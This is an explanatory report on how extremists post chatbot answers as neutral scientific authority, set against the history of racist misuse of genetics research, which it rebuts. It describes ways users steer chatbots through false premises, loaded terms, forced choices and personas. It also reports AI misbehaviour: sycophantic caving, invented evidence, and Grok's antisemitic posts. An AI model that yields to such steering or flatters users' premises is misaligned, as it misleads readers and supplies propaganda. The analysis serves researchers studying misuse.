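# How extremist movements cite chatbot answers as neutral scientific authority

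## What does it mean to cite a chatbot as a neutral authority?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, answer typed questions in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them things they would once have typed into a search engine, and some use the answers to settle arguments. Members of extremist movements also ask them loaded questions about race and intelligence, the Holocaust or supposedly stolen elections. If an answer suits them, they post it as confirmation from an objective machine.

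The practice has four steps. First, a user words, frames or repeats a prompt until the chatbot gives the wanted reply. The user then selects that reply and leaves out the others. Next, the user captures it, either in a screenshot or as a public reply on the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok's account in a thread and get an answer. Finally, the user circulates it as proof. Readers of a screenshot may not see the failed attempts, the earlier conversation or the chatbot's settings.

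The news site Daily Dot reported on antisemitic posters who wanted Grok to confirm that Jews created communism. Grok answered that this was an oversimplification that can promote harmful stereotypes, and one poster shared the answer as evidence that Jewish communists had programmed Grok. After repeated queries, posters got Grok to say that its creators were Jewish, and they used that answer as evidence too, taking it as an admission.

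Extremists who quote chatbots in arguments are borrowing a habit that many other people already have. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 requests that people made to Grok on X between March and May 2025. About 80% were replies in an existing thread. Users wanted a claim checked in 17.8% of the requests, and were challenging a view or looking for supporting arguments in another 12.5%. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) describe users calling on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" that those users take to be neutral, though the researchers infer this from the threads and did not ask the users.

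When an extremist group cites a chatbot, it relies on the machine's authorship to persuade readers, whereas a group that has a chatbot write its leaflet gains nothing by naming it. Much of the writing on extremists and AI concerns uses other than citation. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) lists translation, propaganda and attack planning among the uses that neo-Nazis, Salafi-jihadists and others have found for AI.

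Citing a chatbot as proof differs from being radicalised in private conversation with one. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen, had exchanged about five thousand messages with a companion chatbot he named Sarai. The research network GNET (2025) describes a growing list of extremists who conversed with chatbots. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* recounts a lawsuit in which the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that Gemini sent him to attack Miami's airport and then encouraged his suicide. Google responded that the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. Varga's *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes AI as an instrument that an extremist uses from AI as an environment that changes its user. Varga developed a product that monitors such conversations, so he has a stake in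 the second idea. Someone who posts a chatbot's answer as proof has usually made up their mind already and is closer to using AI as an instrument, to persuade an audience.

### The argument from machine neutrality

People who cite a chatbot screenshot rely on an argument they seldom write out in full. They reason that a machine has no race, party or career to lose, so its agreement with a claim that respectable people reject must be objective. They also believe that its makers tried to prevent such answers, so they give the answer extra weight, as they would a confession.

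Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2023), in *Navigating Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, found parts of this argument on Gab, 4chan, Twitter and in several far-right publications, which they monitored from April to July 2023. Users called its central belief "Tay's Law", which holds that "any sufficiently advanced AI will inevitably become a white supremacist". Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Within hours it was posting slurs and Holocaust denial, because users of 4chan's /pol/ board had coordinated to feed it such material. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release. Most observers concluded that AI badly needed regulation and transparency, but the far right took the episode as evidence of what an AI thinks before anyone censors it.

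Andrew Torba, who founded the social network Gab, expressed the same idea in a post about AI, writing that when unrestricted it "starts talking about taboo truths no one wants to hear". In July 2025 Grok produced a series of antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler, and Torba called the episode a "brief liberation" and a reminder that "the truth is always there, waiting to break free". The Jerusalem Post carried those remarks in an analysis by the research centre of a campaign group, the Combat Antisemitism Movement. Torba also runs a chatbot, Gab AI, which he launched to counter what he saw as the worldview of mainstream chatbots. He would have less need for it if AI drifted rightward by nature.

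*Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) describes the underlying belief that AI is "a logical entity" that reaches extremist conclusions unless a company interferes. People who hold this belief take agreement as the AI's own conclusion and disagreement as evidence of interference, so no answer can count against it.

The complaint that chatbots are politically biased is more modest than Tay's Law and has some merit. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner grant that companies' safeguards sometimes produce political bias, that conservatives raised legitimate objections to it, and that OpenAI took steps to correct it. A user who posts a lopsided answer to show that a chatbot is biased is making a claim about the chatbot, whereas Tay's Law uses the chatbot's answers as evidence for a claim about the world.

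### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot produces text using a model, a language system that engineers train on an enormous quantity of writing. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a passage (a word or part of a word), and software adjusts the model's internal numbers after each attempt to make later predictions slightly more accurate. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Newer models write out working steps in the same way before giving the answer.

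A chatbot gives nearly all the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so its answer hardly varies. When the training text contains conflicting answers to a question, several continuations may each be fairly likely. The software usually picks with some randomness, so a different word early on can change the rest of the answer.

Companies then adjust the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, programmers make a set of new outputs and train the model on those alone, the computer scientist Mark Riedl told 404 Media. In reinforcement learning, they give the model's answers numerical scores. This training shapes the model's tone and its refusals (when it declines all or part of a request). It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

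Gizmodo showed both kinds of instability with a spelling question. It asked Grok which US states have no letter R in their names and got a different answer in a new chat window. When Gizmodo wrongly insisted that "Maine" contains an R, Grok's first reply rejected the claim. When Gizmodo insisted again, Grok agreed and then contradicted itself. Answers to more contentious questions can also vary. Thomas and Schumann (2026), in *Uncensored AI*, tested a chatbot whose conspiracy-minded answers influencers had been sharing as screenshots, and found that the same question sometimes produced a more nuanced reply.

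A chatbot can also keep the same name when its underlying model changes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same scripted conversations about abortion. When the scripted user presented as strongly liberal, the older release took a position in 2 of 50 first answers and 28 of 50 third answers. The newer release took a position in 17 of 50 first answers and 15 of 50 third answers. Among the third answers that took a position, the average score on the study's scale was 9.18 for the older release and 3.93 for the newer one. A citation of Grok therefore means little unless it includes the release, the turn in the conversation and what the user had said before.

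Two further inputs are harder for an onlooker to see. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot's maker or operator gives the model, which users usually can't see. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces xAI's system prompt for Grok 4. It allows the model to disregard a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces a particular format or a partisan response, so xAI evidently knew that people try to force such answers. Changing the prompt's wording can change the answers for all users at once. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" shortly before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

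The other is retrieval, in which the software fetches web pages when the question comes in and the model builds its answer from them. Bobek and colleagues note that Grok draws on current discussion on X. Two people who ask the same question a day apart may get answers based on different pages. If the pages come from a movement's own writers, the answer can repeat the movement's claims back to it.

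### Who counts as an extremist movement

An extremist movement is a loose or organised group that denies some people equal standing or rights because of who they are, or promotes violence for its cause. The definition includes loose groups because many of the people who post screenshots of chatbot answers don't belong to any group with a membership list. The UK government's *Protecting What Matters*, a 2026 policy paper, describes the extreme right in Britain as a fragmented collection of groups, subcultures and leaderless movements, directed more by shared beliefs than by traditional organisations.

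Governments define extremism differently, and all of their definitions draw criticism. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to create a "permissive environment" for either. It excludes lawful debate and the holding of any belief, whatever its substance. Muslim organisations and academics objected when a Labour government adopted this Conservative definition in 2026. John Holmwood, a sociologist quoted in Middle East Eye's *UK government's new counter-extremism measures called 'Prevent on steroids'*, saw a drift into authoritarianism. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls such definitions "inevitably subjective".

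In February 2026, a Cologne court ordered Germany's domestic intelligence agency to stop calling the party Alternative for Germany "confirmed right-wing extremist" until a final ruling (Shelton and Hallam, *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*, 2026). The court still found efforts within the party to undermine the democratic order (Arab News, *German court rules spy service may not label AfD ‘extremist’ for now*, 2026).

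The American dispute is over who decides which groups are listed as extremist. Axios' *MAGA wages campaign to redefine "hate" after Kirk killing* (2025) reports that the FBI cut ties with two monitoring organisations, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) and the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), after an outcry over their entries on Charlie Kirk's group Turning Point USA, and that the ADL withdrew its "Glossary of Extremism". The SPLC counted 1,263 hate and anti-government groups in 2025. Before it published that figure, the Justice Department indicted it for fraud over payments to informants inside such groups, charges that the SPLC calls false, according to Axios' *SPLC report* (2026).

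Neo-Nazis fit any of these definitions. It is harder to classify a commentator with a large following who posts a chatbot's answer about election fraud but does not deny anyone's rights. That person is using the same technique, but using it does not show that someone belongs to an extremist movement.

### Race science and the hereditarian position

Race science is the claim, presented as science, that human races are biological ranks differing by nature in intelligence or conduct. Its roots go back to eighteenth-century naturalists who sorted people by continent and colour. Supporters now often call it "human biodiversity" or "racial realism". The narrower hereditarian position is that genes explain a large part of average differences between groups, above all in IQ scores. A person can hold it without wanting anyone to lose rights, and its proponents commonly say that they are only reporting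 data. In the Scientific American opinion article *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, the scientist David Robert Grimes does not believe them. He also argues that gaps in scores have narrowed much faster than any genetic explanation allows, which points to schooling, nutrition and poverty.

Both sides accept that some genetic variants are more common in some populations than in others. They disagree about whether such variants cause the gaps in test scores, and whether "race" is a sensible way to group people when studying the question.

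Most geneticists reject race as a genetic category, and the science magazine Undark gives the main reasons. Any two people's genomes are likely to be 99.9% identical, and only 10 to 15% of the remaining variation lies between continental populations. Social definitions of race also change. Some US states once defined anyone with a single Black ancestor as Black. Daniel Benjamin, who studies genetics and economics at UCLA, told Undark that comparing groups by how often their members carry trait-linked variants makes no scientific sense, because links found in one ancestry group often predict poorly in another.

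The word "race" also became less common in the *American Journal of Human Genetics*, falling from 22% of articles between 1949 and 1958 to 4% between 2009 and 2018. This count is only a rough guide to what geneticists believe. Many scientists still use race as a social variable, like income, and geneticists still use continental groupings in their research.

A minority of researchers dissent, some of them famous. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, and William Shockley, who shared one for the transistor, both pushed claims about race and intelligence. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton built their careers partly on such claims, and a university that had employed Rushton later disavowed his work. In *How White nationalists mobilize genetics*, the sociologist Aaron Panofsky and two colleagues found that amateur hereditarian psychologists have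 more recently published in OpenPsych, a set of online journals at the margins of academia. A movement looking for citations can therefore find some, and it can also misread respectable papers, as the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 did in his manifesto.

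## How did racist movements use genetics research before chatbots?

In the late 1970s the National Front, a neofascist party in Britain, handed out pamphlets that cited mainstream academic research in support of white supremacy and eugenics. One pamphlet cited the hereditarian psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck and claimed that, according to scientists, "races are born different in all sorts of ways, especially in intelligence". Carlson (2022) reconstructs the episode in the essay *Spread This Like Wildfire!*, partly from letters in *Nature*. Carlson is a population geneticist who wants scientists to organise against the far right, and judges the people involved as a partisan.

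Steven Rose, a biologist and prominent critic of hereditarian research, wrote to *Nature* in 1978 to call on Eysenck and Jensen to publicly dissociate themselves from the party. Both did. Eysenck wrote that he was "absolutely opposed to any form of racism" and that nobody who knew his work or Jensen's could think it implied the party's policies, but he did not dispute the claim about IQ. Jensen replied in similar terms, but added that his left-wing critics were as dogmatic about race as the far right.

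The party then turned to sociobiology, which explains social behaviour through evolution. In 1980 its journal *New Nation* cited the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Richard Dawkins to argue that human genes make a racially integrated society impossible. Rose wrote to *Nature* again. Maynard Smith answered that "there is nothing in modern evolutionary biology which leads to this conclusion". Dawkins was annoyed to see his theory of kin selection (that animals evolve to favour their relatives) brought down to the level of "parochial British politics". He directed much of his letter at Rose and other critics, whom he suspected of a Marxist agenda.

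The National Front had quoted Eysenck and Jensen accurately but attributed to Maynard Smith and Dawkins a view they did not hold. Scientists can completely refute a citation that misrepresents their view, but if the citation is accurate, they can only reject what others do with it. Carlson calls the scientists' responses toothless. The National Front shrank during the 1980s, but its offshoots continued to cite scientific research for support. The British National Party, which the Front's former leader founded, later switched to citing research on the ancient peoples of the British Isles and won more than half a million votes in 2010.

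More aggressive opposition did not work well either. Members of the International Committee Against Racism, an American group, poured water over the sociobiologist E. O. Wilson at a lecture. Carlson sympathises with the group's cause but thinks such stunts let their targets pose as victims and gain academic prestige.

### Ancestry tests at Stormfront

By the 2000s, white nationalists could also buy genetic tests of their own ancestry. These tests compare a customer's DNA with that of reference groups, people whose origins the company believes it knows, and report the resemblance as percentages. The forum Stormfront requires members to be white or European with no Jewish ancestry, so a test result could threaten a person's membership. The sociologists Aaron Panofsky and Joan Donovan studied what happened when members posted their results there.

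*Hate in the Blood* (Grossi and Donovan, 2017) examines 70 discussion threads from 2004 to 2016, containing 3,070 posts. Of these posts, 153 gave test results and another 486 alluded to them. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* (Kampourakis and Fux, 2025) breaks down the 153 posts that gave results. In 51 of them, members listed their results without showing what they had hoped for. In 53, members got the identity they wanted, and in 49 they got an unwelcome surprise or a result they did not know how to read.

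Some replies to unwelcome ancestry results were vicious. When one member reported being 61% European, another offered him a drink that was 61% water and the rest cyanide. But such replies were rare and mostly went to people the regulars took for trolls, according to *Genes for Racists?*, an essay by the research team published by the Society for Cultural Anthropology. In their 2019 journal article on the study, *Genetic ancestry testing among white nationalists*, Panofsky and Donovan conclude that posters put far more energy into repairing the damage from a member's bad result than into using it to exclude anyone.

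Members responded to unwelcome DNA results in two ways. Some rejected the test and trusted their family tree instead, or what the researchers call the "mirror test", in which a person who looks white is white. Others who rejected it claimed that Jewish owners ran the testing companies to confuse white people about their race. A larger group accepted the test but reinterpreted the result. *How white supremacists respond when their DNA says they're not 'white'* (Akpan, 2017) reports that 1,260 of 2,341 replies offered an educational or scientific explanation. If a test put someone at 95% European, for instance, members would dismiss the other 5% as statistical error.

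Some of these explanations used correct genetics. One woman wrote that a test had placed her blonde adopted sister in L3, a maternal lineage of African origin. A member correctly replied that L3 is probably the lineage from which everyone outside Africa descends, and that the DNA in question (a small loop inherited from the mother) has no effect on skin colour or bone structure. Panofsky told Akpan that it would be dangerous to dismiss such people as ignorant, because they often engage with genetic information in very sophisticated ways.

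The study misses members who got an unwelcome result and either kept quiet or left. Paul's *UCLA Study* reports that Panofsky saw no reason to expect a test result to make those who did post give up their ideology. They treated DNA as the authority on race but accepted only the results that suited them, much as other posters now do with chatbots.

### Metapolitics and amateur science

Panofsky later worked with Kushan Dasgupta and Nicole Iturriaga on a wider study, *How White nationalists mobilize genetics*. They examined Stormfront's ancestry threads, the websites and blogs of the "human biodiversity" movement, and the OpenPsych journals. They wanted to explain why people who already hold racist views put so much effort into science.

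Far-right activists practise what they call "metapolitics", which means changing what people regard as true and respectable to say, in the belief that political change will follow. They call their material for this "red pills", after the pill in the film *The Matrix* that shows the hero reality. A meme about genes and IQ, for example, can make a reader think that scientists are hiding something, even if it wins no votes.

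The human biodiversity movement supplies large amounts of such material. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks introduced the phrase "human biodiversity" in a 1995 book arguing that race is a poor framework for human differences, and the movement reversed his meaning. Its main website lists more than 900 articles and essays in about 20 categories. The list mixes papers from mainstream journals such as *Science* with race science and pages from white nationalist sites. Users can paste citations from it when an opponent in an online argument demands them. Few opponents will read them all, and many of the errors take advanced training to spot.

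The movement also hides its authors. Its website credits a "James Wilson" and gives no contact details, and many of its bloggers use pseudonyms. Anonymity protects them from the consequences of their views. According to Panofsky and his colleagues, it also makes the material look like neutral knowledge rather than someone's opinion. Famous names can weaken an argument. Users of the anonymous forum 4chan sometimes complained that citing J. Philippe Rushton in a debate was worthless because opponents immediately rejected him as a racist.

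The OpenPsych journals went further and published new research. Amateurs downloaded public genetic datasets, ran their own statistics and openly reviewed one another's papers. Panofsky and his colleagues compare this to "citizen science", in which people without scientific posts collect or analyse data. The journals' editors said that mainstream journals were biased against them and that their own process was more transparent. Some of the amateurs later published a paper in *Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences*, a journal of the American Psychological Association, and specialists felt obliged to publish a rebuttal. Panofsky and his colleagues think that even this rebuttal gave the amateurs some legitimacy.

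### From a journal article to the Buffalo document

Carlson traced one image from its scientific source to a mass murderer's manifesto. The source was a genome-wide association study (GWAS) published in *Nature Genetics* in July 2018. A GWAS scans many people's DNA for variants that occur more often with a trait. The researchers analysed about 1.1 million people of European descent and found hundreds of variants associated with "educational attainment", the number of years a person spends in school. Researchers often use that number as a stand-in for intelligence because it is easy to collect.

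Less than two months later, on 15 September 2018, an anonymous user opened a 4chan thread about the study. The user had taken the variants with the strongest associations from a supplementary table in the paper and looked up how common each was in European and African populations in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public dataset. The user kept only the variants whose frequency differed most between the two populations and presented them as evidence that Europeans are genetically predisposed to higher intelligence.

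Other people in the thread wanted something easier to share. One of them repeated the analysis and saved the results as an image of a plain table. Within hours the image was circulating in other threads, and users were making new versions and urging one another to spread them. Some sent it to far-right bloggers and YouTubers. Carlson counted more than 5,100 postings of its variants on 4chan and also found it on Reddit, Twitter and Quora. The count measures persistence better than reach, because 4chan's users are anonymous and a few of them could have made many of the posts.

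The 18-year-old white supremacist who murdered Black people at the Buffalo supermarket on 14 May 2022 had posted a 180-page document online. It cited dozens of scientific studies and included a screenshot of the table. The image contained the claim that biological factors contribute to a gap in intelligence between Europeans and Africans, and the killer added that their genetic material was "obviously very different". Although the document does not show that the table led him to murder, it shows that he expected readers to take it as scientific support and that he got it, directly or indirectly, from people who had been passing it around for nearly four years.

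A second image with a similar history comes from a plot that Xing and colleagues published in the journal *Genomics* in 2010. The plot used principal component analysis, which compresses many genetic differences into two or three axes. Each dot is a person, and dots that lie close together usually represent people with more recent common ancestors. Somebody added a bold red title, "The Genetic Reality of Race", and put the paper's real title beneath it in much smaller type. Carlson found more than a thousand 4chan posts with the altered plot over eight years, while other scientists had cited the paper fewer than a hundred times. The altered plot was also reportedly the banner on the Buffalo killer's page on the streaming site Twitch.

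The clusters in such a plot depend heavily on which people the researchers sample. Human genetic variation mostly changes gradually with geographic distance. If researchers sample people from a few distant places, the dots form separate clumps. Adding people from the places in between would fill some of the gaps. The paper by Xing and colleagues was about sampling the world more evenly. Kampourakis and Fux describe a related effect in sets of "ancestry informative markers", which geneticists choose because their frequencies differ between regions. One set of 12 markers sorted people in the 1000 Genomes data perfectly by continent, but only after the researchers had left out people from Mexico, Puerto Rico, Colombia and Peru, whose ancestry is mixed.

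### Why the table does not show what it seems to

The 4chan user also selected variants by how much their frequencies differed. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a study of Europeans finds six variants, each with the same tiny association with schooling. Each variant has two versions, and the table gives the frequency of the one associated with more schooling.

| Variant | Europeans | Africans |
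|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 35% |
| C | 65% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 65% |
| E | 30% | 60% |
| F | 35% | 70% |
| Average of all six | 50% | 50% |

The two populations have the same average across all six variants. Someone who keeps only A, B and C gets averages of 65% and 35%, and a table in which every row favours Europeans. They could use the same study to show the opposite by keeping only D, E and F.

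Even someone who kept every row would have only the variants that a study of Europeans can find. Suppose that 30% of Europeans and no Africans carry a helpful version of variant G, while 30% of Africans and no Europeans carry an equally helpful version of variant H. A study of Europeans could find G but not H, because nobody in its sample has H, and a study of Africans would do the reverse. Robbee Wedow, a co-author of the 2018 study, and colleagues made this point after the murders in *Scientists Must Consider the Risk of Racist Misappropriation of Research*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that if the study had used a million people of African ancestry, the killer's method could have "shown" that Black people have the genetic advantage.

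Genetic associations found in one ancestry group also predict poorly in others, the problem that Daniel Benjamin raised. A variant that a GWAS identifies is often only a marker, which lies near the variant that has the effect and is usually inherited with it. These pairings differ between populations with different histories. A marker could have a frequency of 60% in Europeans and 40% in Africans while the variant that has the effect has a frequency of 50% in both. Comparing the markers would then suggest a difference that does not exist.

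Finally, an association can come from the environment. Suppose two European regions have equal populations, but people in the north average 14 years of school and people in the south 12, purely because the north has more schools. A variant that has no effect on learning might happen to occur in 70% of northerners and 30% of southerners. Across both regions, carriers would average 13.4 years and everyone else 12.6, so the variant would appear to add 0.8 years. Geneticists call this problem population stratification. They correct for it statistically, but the correction can be incomplete, and small remaining errors add up over hundreds of variants.

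### The hereditarian reply

Polygenic scores give hereditarians a better argument than the 4chan table. A polygenic score adds up all the variants that a study has found, weighting each by its estimated effect, so nobody picks the variants by hand. Davide Piffer and Emil Kirkegaard, who both published in OpenPsych, argued that populations differ in how often they carry variants linked to education and IQ, and that natural selection caused the differences. Piffer also compared partial scores for whole nations with estimates of national IQ, a type of figure best known from the work of the psychologist Richard Lynn. Kirkegaard accepts that such comparisons need caution, but he thinks caution should affect how people interpret the scores and is no reason to withhold them.

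A polygenic score removes the hand-picking but keeps the other three problems, and the resulting error can be large. The paper that Kirkegaard and others published in *Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences* compared Jews with Catholics and Lutherans in a long-running Wisconsin study and claimed that higher polygenic scores gave Jews an advantage in IQ. Freese and other researchers in the field found that if the score differences had been causal, the Jewish participants' average IQ should have been four standard deviations, or about 60 points, above that of the others. Their actual average was only slightly higher. *How White nationalists mobilize genetics* explains that most of the difference in scores therefore reflected something other than genes that raise IQ. Comparisons between nations are even weaker, because nations also differ in wealth, health and schooling.

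Hugh-Jones (2022), who is not part of the hereditarian camp, makes a more careful version of the argument in *On Nazis who read genetics*. He is an outsider to genetics but has co-written research in the field. He objects when geneticists call comparisons between populations impossible. Sickle cell disease, for example, is more common in some populations because the mutation behind it protects against malaria, and geneticists do study how far genes explain differences in height between peoples. He suggests that researchers could estimate a genetic score's causal effect by comparing siblings, who share a family background, and then calculate what would happen if one group had the other's scores.

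He is right that the difficulty is practical. But sickle cell disease depends on a single well-understood gene, while schooling depends on many variants with tiny effects and on how a society runs its schools. Comparing siblings removes much of the environmental confounding within one population, but it does not make the estimates valid in another. Hugh-Jones himself notes that the calculation might give a different answer if it started from the other group. He cites no result of this kind for intelligence, and Wedow and his co-authors say there is no evidence of genetic differences in cognitive performance between racial or ancestral groups. The table's faults mean that it is not evidence of a difference, though they don't prove that the true difference is zero.

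The movement now has newer research to cite. In April 2026, Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues published an analysis of ancient DNA from 15,836 people from West Eurasia. Among many other findings, they reported that combinations of genetic variants that predict cognitive test performance in living people had become more common there over ten thousand years. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) describes how proponents of race science now cite ancient DNA and polygenic scores, and argues that the evidence contradicts their claims. Akbari's analysis tracked changes over time within one region, so it can't be used to rank people from that region against people from elsewhere.

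### What geneticists proposed

After the Buffalo shooting, geneticists disagreed about what they should change. Some proposed communicating better, but the consortium behind the 2018 study already published an FAQ with its papers that warned readers not to use the findings to compare Europeans with Africans. Users in the 4chan thread made that comparison anyway, and the image from the thread didn't include the warning.

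Others wanted to change the research itself. In *Confronting the "Weaponization" of Genetics by Racists Online and Elsewhere* (2024), Panofsky, Dasgupta and colleagues urge geneticists to give up routine practices that feed eugenic thinking and to answer misuse where it occurs outside academia. *Typological thinking in human genomics research*, also from 2024, attributes some of the prominence of scientific racism to the habit of sorting people into types. This criticism also applies to figures, since a plot that colours people by continent and omits those in between needs little editing to become a meme. A plainer figure, however, would not have stopped anyone from making the schooling table out of raw numbers. The hereditarian researchers te Nijenhuis, Pesta and Fuerst, one of them an OpenPsych author, replied to Panofsky's group in a letter, *Genetics and Scientific Values* (2025).

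Wedow and his co-authors wanted institutions to weigh the risks to society before research begins. American ethics boards may consider only the risks to individual participants, and most genomic studies do not undergo even that review because they use data without names. Wedow and his colleagues suggest that funders could require applicants to plan for social risks, but say they are not advocating censorship. Erik Parens of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, sympathises with people who, after the Buffalo shooting, would ban research on the genetics of education, but he argues against a ban, according to the center's *The Genomics of Social Traits is Contentious. And an Opportunity*.

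Professional bodies have also become more willing to rebut misuse in public. In 1998 Glayde Whitney, a former president of the Behavior Genetics Association, wrote the foreword to the autobiography of the white supremacist David Duke. The association's leaders found this disagreeable but stressed that academic freedom protected it. In June 2025 the association issued the *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research*, condemning the use of its field to support claims about behavioural differences between socially defined groups. The association explained that heritability describes differences among individuals within a population, and that a heritable trait can still change with the environment. Lala, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Impediments to countering racist pseudoscience*, suggest that such corrections have had limited success because many people already believe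 in fixed genetic types, and schools and universities have done little to teach them otherwise.

The sharpest dispute is over access to data. For a later study of educational attainment, the researchers put the summary statistics (the estimated effect of each variant) behind a login page. Users need an institutional email address and must promise not to compare ancestral groups. Hugh-Jones calls this shameful and foolish. He argues that scientists normally criticise bad analyses after they are made rather than prevent them. He also expects the rule to backfire, because people dabbling in far-right ideas will hear that geneticists are hiding their data and conclude that the data support the far right. He adds that once a field can block research for being dangerous, people will use that power against rivals.

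Hugh-Jones gives no evidence that restrictions have pushed anyone towards extremism, but his prediction fits what Panofsky and his colleagues observed. The human biodiversity movement already presents its claims as forbidden knowledge, and Kirkegaard publicised the login page as an offence against open science. The benefit of the restriction is also doubtful in the case that prompted the debate, because the 4chan user needed only a paper's list of its strongest variants and a public table of frequencies. Restricting the full statistics does little good if the paper still prints that list. The restriction would do more to hinder the OpenPsych authors' elaborate scores, but it also shuts out honest researchers without a university address.

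### From the table to the chatbot answer

People who post chatbot answers also select a result and leave out its context, but they need far less skill. The 4chan user had to find a supplementary table, understand it and match it with a second dataset, and the result addressed only one claim. A chatbot user can type a question in the middle of an argument, get an answer written for that argument, and ask again if they don't like it.

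A chatbot also avoids the problem that 4chan users had with Rushton, because its answers aren't tied to a psychologist's record. The human biodiversity website had to hide its authors to get a similar effect.

A chatbot's answer also has no author who can object when extremists misuse it, though such objections may have been a weak remedy. Rose could challenge Maynard Smith by name, and Maynard Smith could say that his science did not support the National Front. Wedow could explain what his own study had measured. A chatbot's company can apologise or change the model, but it never held the view in the screenshot, and believers in Tay's Law will count the apology as more interference. A critic can ask the chatbot to retract its answer, but the person with the screenshot can ignore the new one.

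## How do users get a chatbot to say what they want?

A user can influence an answer by how they word the question, what they say afterwards, and what they leave out of the screenshot. Most measurements of these effects come from researchers asking models scripted questions, usually on milder subjects than race science. These studies show which techniques change answers and by how much, but not how often extremists use them.

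### False premises and loaded words

A user can build a disputed claim into a question. Someone who asks why the authorities are hiding a fact assumes that the fact exists, and an answer that only explains why leaves that assumption unchallenged. *Does Artificial Intelligence Dream of Antisemitism?* (Morris, 2023) describes an image that a 4chan user posted in March of that year. It showed an apparent conversation in which the user asked a chatbot why it hated Jews, and the chatbot gave reasons.

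Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries that varied in how strongly they assumed the claim was true. The five levels ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which write out working steps before answering, still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70% when the query demanded an article.

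The researchers also read 240 answers that supported false claims, along with the working steps behind them. In 43% of them, the model had selected supportive information, omitted contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it had invented evidence, nearly always when asked for a written article. Sathyanathan and her colleagues suspect that models treat agreement as what the user wants. They add that a model can often detect a wrong step in mathematics but gets fewer signals that a factual assumption was wrong.

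Companies can't fix this just by making models challenge premises more often. Most questions rest on true premises, and *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak fact-checking leads models to reject premises merely because they can't prove them.

Loaded words in a question can shift a chatbot's answer even when the question contains no false claim. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of political questions that were identical except for terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the answers differed by 0.74 points on average, in the direction the words implied. Questions built on opposing political premises produced a difference of 1.14 points. Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven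 models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for three closed commercial models. This may be because each term appears in the training text alongside the views of the people who use it, though the experiment could not test this.

### Forced choices and rankings

A user who demands a yes or no, a multiple-choice letter or a percentage leaves the model no room to add caveats or reject the question. The short answer also fits in a screenshot. In the same experiment, changing the political terms made the downloadable models switch sides in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs, but in only 9.8% when they could write freely. In eight of the ten models, however, loaded premises had more influence on free text than on multiple-choice answers.

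The answer format can change which model looks most biased. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), one small model had the highest bias score on ambiguous questions when it had to choose from a list, and the lowest when it could write its own answer.

A one-word answer can also hide a refusal. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, told 106 models to reply only "yes" or "no" to questions about everyday decisions. Some wrote longer replies, and a human coder read 47 that began with "no". The coder judged that 24 of them were refusals or meant "it depends" rather than "no". If the models had followed the instruction, a reader would have seen only the "no".

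Users can ask a chatbot to rank groups, which presupposes that the groups belong on a single scale and leaves only their order to decide. The @GrokSet conversations include an argument on X about whether the Quran or the Hindu scriptures were more scientific. Grok called it a tough call but said the Quran's clarity "might edge it out". Models also contain stereotypes that could affect these rankings. Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026) reports that models associate Jewish names with intelligence, power and privilege, even when their output isn't openly offensive.

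### Personas and borrowed tone

A user can tell a model to adopt a persona, meaning a character or manner of speaking. The model then answers as that character plausibly would, which may differ from its usual answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* cites research in which a persona in the system prompt influenced the political answer more than the choice of model did.

Migliarini and colleagues looked for ways users steer Grok on X. They ran its replies through Detoxify, software that scores text for abusive language, and three people read all 366 replies it flagged (0.09% of the total). Two patterns stood out. In the first, users assigned Grok a persona. One asked for a post about deadly floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with swearing. In the second, Grok copied the user's tone. After a user swore at it and used a slur, Grok gave a correct but foul-mouthed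 explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Personas did not always work. When a user asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "Jewish subversion", Grok talked about the cartoon and dismissed the phrase as conspiracy material.

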